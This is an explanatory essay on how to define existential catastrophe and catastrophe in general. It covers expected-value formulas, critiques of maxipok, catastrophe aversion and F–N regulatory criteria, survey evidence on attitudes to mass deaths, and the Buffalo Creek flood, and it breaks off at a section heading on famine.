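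Greaves applies three readings of "potential" to a similar case, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". In it, a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, this dictatorship would not reduce humanity's potential, because the best future is still possible under it. On a strict reading, even extinction might not reduce that potential, because it is physically possible, though absurdly unlikely, that random fluctuations will reassemble humanity atom by atom.

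Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading too. Many of the dangers that worry people are dangers because humanity will probably not act well, and a definition that assumes it will act as well as possible leaves them out.

The third possibility is that potential means expected value, the average of the possible values of the future, each weighted by its probability. Greaves accepts this reading and concludes that it would be less confusing to drop the word "potential" and define existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value.

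### The loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed doing this in 2015. On their definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large part of the future's expected value. Greaves turns this into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given extinction])

Here V is the value of how the world goes, and E[V] is its expected value given present evidence. The left side is the expected value that C would remove. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would remove, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 percent, though 50 percent would also be reasonable. The extinction in the formula is painless, so the benchmark measures the loss of the future without including the suffering caused by a particular way of dying.

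Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the present outlook is worth 100. A dictatorship then takes over the world. If it lasts until humanity dies out, the future is worth 2, but there is a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it and fully restore the earlier outlook. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98. The takeover therefore removes 97.02 of the original 100, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 percent, even though the best possible future could still happen.

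The choice of α matters more when the chance of escape is higher. If the chance were 20 percent, the outlook would be worth 21.6 and the takeover would have removed 78.4, which is enough to qualify if α is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. The takeover stops qualifying once the chance of escape reaches about 8 percent with α at 90 percent, or almost 50 percent with α at 50 percent. Nobody can estimate the prospects of a future revolution that precisely, so the formula is better for explaining what is at issue than for classifying real events.

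Humanity can suffer several existential catastrophes under this definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that if people enter the regime and later lose their slight hope of escape, both events qualify, because each destroys most of the expected value that was left. The second event qualifies only if life under the regime is almost worthless. If that life is worth nothing, the 1 percent chance of escape is worth 1, and losing it destroys all the remaining expected value. If that life is worth 2, as in the example above, losing the chance only reduces expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third. In both cases, the loss is about a hundredth of what the takeover destroyed. It can still be an existential catastrophe because the definition compares each loss with the expected value that remained just before it.

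If people do overthrow the regime, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", the opposite of an existential catastrophe. They borrow J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and suggest the origin of life as an earlier example. The concept lets them resolve the puzzle about permanence, since the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the escape made up for it.

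### Helping someone across the road

Expected value is judged in advance. One could instead define an existential catastrophe by what actually happens, as an event that leads to the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves tests this simpler definition with a case in which someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later the result is a permanent world tyranny. Under the simpler definition, helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe.

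Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange". The verdict would not mean that anyone has to stop helping strangers, because nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in tyranny.

Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would exclude the road crossing, but it would also exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe. Deaths by drowning are part of the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, whereas the tyranny is a remote effect of the road crossing. Most of what humanity loses by extinction lies in the millions of years afterwards, so it is not part of the event either.

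Under the expected-value definition, helping is not an existential catastrophe, because at the time it makes a tyranny no more likely than refusing would, so the expected loss is zero. But this definition makes the classification depend on what the evidence supported at the time. A takeover that seemed almost certain to last remains an existential catastrophe even if the dictator has an accident a week later and the regime falls.

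### The secret lock-in

If the classification depends on probabilities, we have to specify which ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, those that the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked them out correctly. She illustrates a problem with this choice using another dictatorship, which has AI technology that makes it impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good reason to hope, and a resistance movement forms, but one day the public discovers the truth.

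Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the discovery only revealed it. Whether the formula gives the same answer depends on what "E[V given C]" means.

It could mean *conditioning* on C. Conditioning on an event means discarding every possibility in which it does not happen and keeping the rest in their existing proportions. The result is what one should believe on learning that it happened. Suppose the public had put the chance that a dictatorship would be permanent at 10 percent, with permanence worth 2 and overthrow worth 100. The outlook was worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.2. Conditional on the discovery, the dictatorship is almost certainly permanent and the outlook is worth about 2. The discovery appears to have lowered the outlook's value by about 88.2, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under conditioning.

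Greaves's alternative is *counterfactual imaging*, which evaluates an event by what would follow if it were made to happen. This means working out, for each possibility in which the event does not occur, what it would have led to with the past unchanged. A falling barometer needle is good evidence of a storm, so conditioning on the fall makes a storm more likely. But pushing the needle down does not cause a storm, so imaging leaves the chance of one unchanged. Likewise, if the dictatorship was in fact vulnerable, convincing but false evidence of its permanence would not have made it permanent. Imaging on the discovery of lock-in therefore leaves the chance of permanence at 10 percent and the outlook at 90.2, so the discovery involves no loss.

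Both readings would probably lead to the same decisions. Greaves points out that suppressing the discovery would not weaken the dictatorship. She prefers imaging because it distinguishes a catastrophe from the news of one.

Even with imaging, the result depends on how one describes the event. If the earlier outlook is worth 100, "a dictatorship takes over" lowers it by only 9.8 on the public's evidence, which is too little to qualify as an existential catastrophe, while "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed" lowers it by 98, which is enough. Greaves wants the secret takeover to count even if nobody outside the inner circle ever learns the truth, and this seems to work only if the description includes the takeover's permanence.

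Objective chances, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, would avoid this problem, because the real prospects of recovery were poor from the day of the takeover, whatever anyone believed. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event could change that. The chances would then have to come from a less detailed description of the world, like President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis had been between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this could work, but it would require specifying which level of description counts and why, and she considers evidential probabilities simpler.

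Definitions based on expectations give an awkward result for past events. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everybody now knows it, present expectations already include the takeover, so there is no further loss to count. The natural reply is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had just before it, and to say that it *was* an existential catastrophe.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

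Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, while the formula requires only a large one. Greaves's last case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering", meets the formula but not Bostrom's definition. A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, more than would be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. The sadist and the victims die, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200.

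If there are enough victims, their suffering cancels out all the good in the rest of the future. The total falls from 100 to 0, as it would if humanity died out. The episode therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under the formula, even though anyone born in 2200 has the same prospects as if it had never happened.

Greaves excludes the case by adding the word "permanent". Her preferred definition is an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with evidential probabilities and counterfactual imaging. She thinks the case is unrealistic, and that the dangers people worry about would lower welfare for the whole future, so a narrower definition keeps attention on them. She does not claim that the torture is less bad than extinction. Her definition is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but someone who wants a name for the worst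 things that could happen should leave out "permanent", since the sadist's century would be one of them.

"Permanent" also has to allow for a small chance of recovery, or the original puzzle returns. It presumably means that the outlook stays poor for as far ahead as the evidence lets us predict, not that recovery is impossible.

### Where an event happens and whom it affects

A catastrophe may be called "global" because it happens all over the world or because it affects the whole world. Only the effects matter for whether a catastrophe is existential. Greaves explains that humanity's survival need not be survival on Earth because "physical location has no intrinsic moral importance".

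Suppose the world's governments have placed their armies and police under one automated system, controlled from a single building. One night, a small group walks in, changes the passwords and can never be removed. If life under the group's permanent rule is worth 2 out of 100, the seizure is an existential catastrophe, even though it took place in one building and killed nobody.

Suppose a disaster kills all 50 million people in a country and everyone else recovers fully. The direct loss is about one part in 200 million of Bostrom's 10 million billion possible future lives. The event is an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions only if it also damages the prospects of the rest of humanity, for example by starting a world war. It may still be existential, in a different sense of the word, for the people who lived there.

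In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish where a disaster starts from how far it spreads by asking how a risk begins to cause damage, how it grows into a global catastrophe and how it reaches everyone. People have a chance to stop it at each stage. An engineered virus that escapes from one laboratory begins as a local accident, and good biosecurity, early quarantine or a few well-supplied islands could each keep it from causing human extinction.

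### Whose values

Any definition of existential catastrophe that covers more than extinction depends on a view of what makes a future valuable. Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach "techno-utopian" and say it draws on three main beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable for people to become more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that total well-being should be as large as possible, which favours creating more happy people. Strong longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of present choices should take priority over their effects now. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

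Cremer and Kemp illustrate the result with a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but make no major technological progress. Bostrom's classification puts this under permanent stagnation, in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many readers will find that absurd. Ord defends the general idea by comparing humanity to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child does not suffer now, but it has lost most of what its life could have been. The comparison is persuasive if a longer and more advanced future would be enormously better than a billion good years on Earth, which Cremer and Kemp's readers may doubt.

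The later definitions are meant to avoid this dispute by leaving the values open. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot identify threats to humanity's potential before we know what that potential is. They also suspect that abstract definitions hide their authors' values, whereas Bostrom at least stated his openly.

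There is a good answer to part of this objection, since people who disagree about the best future can still agree that an asteroid impact would rule out nearly all the good ones. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are unsure what is valuable should keep their options open. The answer is weaker when the protection is itself a danger. For example, Bostrom has considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction. Whether such a system would save humanity's future or destroy it depends on how much privacy and freedom matter, and people would have to decide whether to use it before a Long Reflection could settle that question.

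Population ethics raises a more technical problem. On a simple "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Preventing future people from being born then harms nobody, and the worst thing about extinction is what it does to people alive today. On this view, killing everyone is only about 1 percent worse than killing 99 percent. With these values, Greaves's formula would count a war that killed 95 percent of humanity as an existential catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. The formula can still be applied, but it picks out different events and no longer gives special weight to the loss of the distant future.

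The formula fails if extinction is not bad. Some people think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and others think that humans do more harm to animals than good to one another. If extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and an event that changed nothing would meet the test, because zero is greater than a negative number. Greaves says that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who deny this need a different benchmark. She adds that even they will probably want a term that covers a permanent world tyranny.

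Bostrom replies that concern about existential catastrophe does not depend on utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project to which people owe loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and most people probably have strong preferences about the future that extinction would frustrate. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, and mention Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. But none of these reasons obviously makes extinction millions of times worse than the death of 99 percent of humanity. Bostrom concedes that moral theories may differ substantially on how much priority the problem deserves.

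Cremer and Kemp would rather have researchers study what might cause extinction or a global catastrophe without first deciding how bad it would be, while ethicists and the public debate which futures are worth wanting. This separation seems right for extinction, which one can define without mentioning value. It would also reduce the common confusion between existential catastrophe and extinction. Journalists, for example, have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

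Bostrom says that his first two classes of existential catastrophe, extinction and stagnation, are purely descriptive, but that the classes involving flawed or ruined futures require a value judgement. Greaves doubts that describing those futures in neutral terms would remove the disagreement between people with different values. They might then agree on which events count as existential catastrophes, but they would still disagree about how bad those events are.

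### Terrible losses below the line

A disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis suggests the term "non-existential trajectory changes" for lasting losses that leave most of humanity's potential intact, and adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important". But under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that the rule downgrades other global catastrophes, and that nobody understands society well enough to say which disasters would alter humanity's long-term course.

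An appeal to expected value answers part of the complaint. Suppose a war kills a tenth of humanity and has a 1 percent chance of causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If the collapse would be almost as bad as extinction, the war lowers the expected value of humanity's future by about 1 percent and is not an existential catastrophe. But 1 percent of Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives is 100 trillion, so even someone who cares only about the distant future has overwhelming reason to prevent the war. Ord similarly treats large catastrophes as "risk factors", which can make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. On this reasoning, though, the war matters mainly because of what might follow it, which will not satisfy someone who thinks that 820 million deaths deserve a high priority in themselves.

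Maxipok can also go wrong by the standards of people who do put the distant future first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the whole future 5 percent less valuable.

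The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 marks the situation without the action, and 1 the situation with it. Suppose a world government raises P from 0.99 to 1 but lowers K from 100 to 95. Greater safety adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the worse future subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5, for a net loss of 4. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 percent loss in the future's value is not an existential catastrophe.

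Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, and has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. He suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. If so, a 5 percent loss would seldom last, and avoiding disaster would be nearly all that mattered. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it anything from wonderful to terrible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A dictator might never discover what is good, or might discover it and not care.

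## Many deaths at once compared with the same deaths spread out

The loss of humanity's future can explain why killing everyone is worse than killing almost everyone, but hardly any disaster comes near that scale. If a thousand people drown when a ferry sinks, humanity's long-term prospects are much the same as if they had drowned one at a time in rivers and swimming pools. Newspapers worldwide would report the sinking, but few would mention the separate drownings. If the sinking is also worse, then part of what makes an event a catastrophe is that many people die at once.

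### Catastrophe aversion

Economists usually approach the question by comparing risks. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has more of its probability on very low and very high totals. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the less catastrophic risk. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance, and someone who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral.

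Suppose a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning this year, so the expected number of deaths is one. If their risks are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody drowns and a 26 percent chance that two or more do, but the chance that ten or more drown is only about one in ten million. If they are all on a ferry that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sinking with everyone aboard, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody drowns and a 0.1 percent chance that all thousand do. Catastrophe-averse people prefer the independent risks, even though somebody is much more likely to die under them.

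The definition compares risks before anyone knows how many people will die, so it addresses a slightly different question from whether a thousand deaths in one event are worse than a thousand separate deaths. If exactly a thousand people are certain to die this year, the total is the same whether they die together or apart, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. So a person could be catastrophe averse only because they fear a high total, without thinking deaths are worse when they come together.

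### Sharing a risk fairly

The simplest case has two people and an expected total of one death.

| Arrangement | Risk to each person | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is certain to die and the other is safe | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has a separate coin toss | 50% and 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin decides for both | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
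| One coin decides which of them dies | 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most people would probably think it unfair to put the whole risk on one person. But if two people have separate coin tosses instead, there is a 25 percent chance that both die. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers to share risks equally must be willing to gamble on that number, and so cannot also be catastrophe averse.

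The two-person case shows why. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values of outcomes with no deaths, one death and two deaths. The certain death of one person is worth u(1), and the separate coin tosses are worth ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2). The coin tosses are better only if

u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2)

This means that the first death makes things worse by more than the second does. A catastrophe-averse person believes the reverse.

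The conflict also arises with less extreme risks. If two people have independent risks of 10 and 50 percent, the chance that both die is 5 percent. If each has a 30 percent risk instead, the expected number of deaths is still 0.6, but the chance that both die is 9 percent. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 45 to 49 percent. Both chances rise because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

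Keeney (1980) explains in a companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, that the problem arises with projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risks and a different group gets the benefits. Spreading the risk over more people would be fairer, but if their risks are independent, it would also make a high death toll slightly more likely.

Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. If a single coin toss decides which of the two people dies, they have equal risks and there is no chance that both die. Officials can sometimes arrange this, for example by holding a lottery for a scarce drug. They usually can't do it with industrial hazards, because an explosion at one plant does not prevent an explosion at another. Rheinberger and Treich quote Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who concluded in 1990 that planners can achieve only one of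 three goals: minimizing deaths, equalizing risks or avoiding catastrophes. That seems too pessimistic where a lottery is possible.

The lottery also shows a limit of judging outcomes by the number of deaths. Exactly one person dies whether a coin or an official chooses the victim, so no function of the death toll can explain why the coin seems fairer. A later paper, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore separates the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths.

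### Sharing a common fate

People sometimes have good reason to prefer that deaths come together. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who have to fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four risk of dying however the family divides. If they take separate aircraft, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that everyone lives, and otherwise nobody in the family is left to grieve.

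The US President and Vice President avoid travelling together. If each flight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal crash, sharing a plane would give a one-in-a-thousand chance that both die. Flying separately would reduce that chance to one in a million, but nearly double the chance that at least one of them dies.

Both choices make sense because they protect different things. A mother who survives the rest of her family has lost almost everything, but a Vice President can run the government if the President dies. People can make either choice without believing that a death is better or worse in itself because someone else died at the same time.

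Some experiments with real money also suggest that people prefer to suffer losses together, apparently because losing money is less painful when everyone else loses it too. Rheinberger and Treich report that in a 2014 study by Andreas Friedl and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for insurance when their risks were independent than when they would all lose at once.

The argument becomes less attractive as the group grows. Equality among the people affected is greatest when everybody dies or nobody does. A planner who cared only about that equality and the expected number of deaths would prefer a one-in-8.2-billion chance of killing everyone on Earth to the certain death of one person. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, but it would also prevent all later generations from existing, which Parfit thought was the worst thing about it.

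The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses another example to argue for giving large disasters extra weight. One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million problem first, because he thinks that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population at the time, would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. This is plausible, since a country might not survive losing most of its people.

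### F–N criteria

Some safety regulators give large accidents extra weight through an F–N criterion. F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, and the regulator requires that, for every N,

F ≤ C/Nᵃ

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent a determines how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. With C = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

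| Deaths | Permitted frequency if a = 1 | Permitted frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100 million years |

Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that when a = 1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the limit. In this example the product is 0.01. When a = 2, the product falls to 0.0001 for accidents that kill 100, so the regulator is a hundred times stricter about them. Rheinberger and Treich treat any exponent above 1 as catastrophe averse. They report that various European countries use F–N criteria.

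Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. One reason is that a plant fails if it exceeds the limit for any one size of accident, however safe it is otherwise. Suppose that C = 0.01 and a = 1, and that one plant is exactly at the limit for every size of accident up to 1,000 deaths. It passes, although it will kill about one person every 13 years on average. A second plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills exactly 100 people once in 9,000 years. It fails because the limit for 100 deaths is once in 10,000 years, even though it kills only one person every 90 years on average and can never kill 1,000 at once.

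The result also depends on what the regulator counts as one system. If ten plants each have an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, each could pass. But if one company ran all ten as a single site, the site would have such an accident once in 1,000 years and would fail.

Evans and Verlander instead recommend minimising expected disutility, the probability-weighted average of the harm assigned to each possible accident. A regulator could still be catastrophe averse under this rule by making the assigned harm rise faster than the number of deaths. But the rule would account for every possible accident, and the regulator would have to say how much worse the large ones are.

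### What people prefer

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones. If this were true, regulators could defend catastrophe aversion as what the public wants. Most evidence since then suggests it isn't, at least when people answer surveys.

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff challenged the assumption in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10 percent.

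Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012 that involved choices about lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed, but the studies' questions differed so much that the tally is hard to interpret.

In one of the studies, published in 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people directly whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents there. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were. When they had to spend a safety budget on preventing one kind or the other, 23 percent chose large accidents. Because the number of deaths was the same in both cases, this is good evidence of how people view deaths that happen together, although it isn't strictly a test of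 catastrophe aversion as Rheinberger and Treich define it. People may also have judged the separate accidents worse because they thought a railway with 25 fatal accidents must be badly run.

Other studies mostly measured a concern for fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin (1988) described 100 islanders at risk from a disease and a limited supply of serum. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the 50 southerners with a 15 percent risk. Ten deaths were expected either way, and 52 of 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the possible death tolls more spread out. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without, so participants can hardly have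 been choosing a larger risk of catastrophe. Their answers were almost identical when Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer.

Even studies with almost the same design have produced opposite results. In a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, Max Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Valerie Abbott (1982) asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent one-in-a-hundred risk of death for each member. The independent risks carry a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death, which fits catastrophe aversion. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the experiment, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

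People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves exactly 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option. When it described the same results as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. When James Druckman (2001) mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths, 43 percent chose the certain option. It is hard to tell which of these answers reflects what people really want.

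The kind of hazard may also affect the answers. A Japanese study by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents. Rheinberger (2010) found the opposite for road accidents. He modelled an accident's harm as the number of deaths raised to a power, which he estimated at 0.84. On that estimate, an accident that kills 100 people is about as bad as 48 accidents that kill one person each. People have some control over their safety on the road and almost none over a reactor, and they tend to dread nuclear accidents.

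Officials may be more averse than the public to many deaths at once. In 1991, Philippe Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, but the sample was very small, and the administrators were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking about their jobs. In a Swedish study from 2012, the public preferred preventing frequent accidents that killed one person to preventing large accidents. Among administrators in the same study, about 40 percent preferred to prevent small accidents, another 40 percent large ones, and the rest had no preference.

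People in these studies generally did not show catastrophe aversion, with nuclear power as a possible exception. But all the choices were hypothetical, most participants were American or European, and most questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The results are weak evidence of what people would think of a risk to millions. Some participants may also have failed to grasp large numbers. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people valued saving a given number of lives less when more lives were at risk, an effect they called "psychophysical numbing". Someone may prefer to prevent small accidents because 200,000 deaths seem no worse to them than 100,000, but that is a poor reason for a regulator to do the same.

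*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* argues that no formula based only on the number of deaths is adequate, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it alarmed the public and led to much stricter regulation. A crowded bus that falls off a mountain road may kill forty people but provide little information about the risk on other buses.

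### What the Buffalo Creek flood destroyed

A large disaster may also do harm beyond the deaths it causes. The best-known case is the flood in Buffalo Creek, a narrow valley in West Virginia with sixteen small towns. On 26 February 1972, a coal company's dam of mining waste collapsed and sent about 132 million gallons of water and sludge down the valley. The flood killed 125 of the valley's roughly 5,000 people and left more than 4,000 homeless.

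The sociologist Kai Erikson studied the survivors using interviews, legal depositions, psychiatric evaluations, questionnaires and letters to their lawyers, according to the editor's note to *Trauma at Buffalo Creek* (1998). He concluded that they had suffered a collective trauma as well as their individual ones. He defined this as harm to the ties between people and to their "sense of community" (quoted in de Young, *Collective Trauma*). *Disaster at Buffalo Creek. Loss of communality at Buffalo Creek*, his paper on the subject, reports that survivors became apathetic and seemed to have forgotten how to care for one another, and that the community had apparently been "stronger than the sum of its parts".

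Erikson explained how Buffalo Creek differed from other disasters in the WV History Film Project's *Transcript of interview with Kai Erikson* (1993). Everyone in the valley knew everyone else, at least by sight or reputation, so the 125 deaths affected them all. In a suburb of a Massachusetts city, he thought, relatives from outside would have come to help. People in Buffalo Creek normally turned to their neighbours, who had all been hit too. When he returned years later, he found a pleasant place with the same name, but many of the people he had known lived elsewhere and the old community no longer existed.

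*Disaster at Buffalo Creek. Family and character change at Buffalo Creek* reports that psychiatric teams found traumatic reactions in 80 percent of survivors, and that these persisted two years after the flood. Some of the evidence, however, came from a lawsuit in which survivors had reason to emphasise their losses. A study of one valley also cannot show how the same people would have fared if the 125 deaths had been spread over several decades.

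It is unclear how much of the damage came from the deaths. The flood destroyed about four in five of the homes along the creek. A bookseller's description of *Everything in Its Path*, Erikson's book on the disaster, says survivors were then crowded into trailers "with no concern for former neighborhoods". A psychiatrist's account, *Disaster at Buffalo Creek. Discussion of the Buffalo Creek disaster*, reports that trauma kept rising during this long displacement. Emptying the valley for a reservoir and scattering its people might have destroyed the community without killing anyone. More of the community might have survived if officials had housed old neighbours together after the flood.

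Concentration still mattered, because so many people lost their homes and neighbours at the same time that few were left to help the others. But deaths were only some of these concentrated losses. A concentrated disaster also doesn't always break a community apart. De Young describes how mourners gathered after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and covered the fence around the site with flowers, letters and toys. She also treats the AIDS epidemic as a collective trauma, although its victims died one at a time.

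### Each death counts the same

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by a value per life. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency's value was about 8 million dollars at the time of their review. The ethical case for this method is that a passenger who drowns with a thousand others when a ferry sinks loses just as much as someone who drowns alone in a river.

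Giving large accidents extra weight can therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or 150 accidents that would each kill one. If the regulator weighs each accident by the square of its death toll, the large accident scores 10,000 and the small ones score 150 in total. The regulator prevents the large one, and 50 more people die than if it had prevented the small ones. It would make the same choice even if there were 9,000 small accidents.

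Another objection applies to any rule under which harm rises faster than the total number of deaths. Such a rule makes the value of protecting one village depend on how many people die elsewhere, even if the village cannot affect those deaths. Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars find this hard to accept. The dependence makes more sense if the deaths elsewhere have filled the hospitals or killed the doctors, because the village is then in more danger, but a simple count of expected deaths would already reflect that.

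Someone who counts every death equally can also accept most of what Erikson found. On this view, the Buffalo Creek flood was worse than 125 scattered deaths because thousands of survivors lost their homes, their neighbours and the help they would normally have relied on. This view counts those losses along with the deaths, so they are not "beyond the sum". Erikson's evidence is about what happened to survivors, so it does not show that the community had a value apart from its value to people. The destruction of a people is a harder case, because a language or way of life may disappear without any survivor feeling its loss.

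This approach seems better than a fixed bonus for large accidents because it can treat an air crash among strangers differently from a flood that destroys a town, even if the same number die. It also counts each smoker's death in full, even though smokers die separately. A law that counts only deaths from a single incident would need some other justification, such as the difficulty of proving what caused many scattered deaths. However, bereavement and the loss of a community are much harder to measure than deaths, so a regulator may leave them out.

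## Whether a slow disaster is a disaster

In 1961 the American sociologist Charles Fritz defined a disaster as an event "concentrated in time and space" that puts a society, or a fairly self-sufficient part of one, in severe danger. The event must also cause losses heavy enough to stop some or all of the society's essential functions. *Defining disasters in the new mobilities paradigm* (Hsu, 2016) calls this one of the most influential classical definitions.

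Fritz's definition clearly covers a tornado that flattens a town, but it excludes an airliner crash and a famine that lasts several years. The crash is concentrated enough, but the passengers are not a self-sufficient part of society, and society keeps functioning without them. The famine may well stop a society from functioning, but it is not concentrated in time.

The definition suited the cases researchers had at the time. The sociologist Allen Barton, who reviewed the field in the early 1960s, describes its origins in a chapter of *What Is a Disaster?* (Perry and Quarantelli, eds., 2005). The surgeons general of the US armed forces wanted to know what disasters could teach them about coping with an enemy attack. Apart from some work on wartime bombing, researchers had mostly studied tornadoes, explosions and floods that struck one town or a few neighbouring ones.

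### The case for leaving famine out

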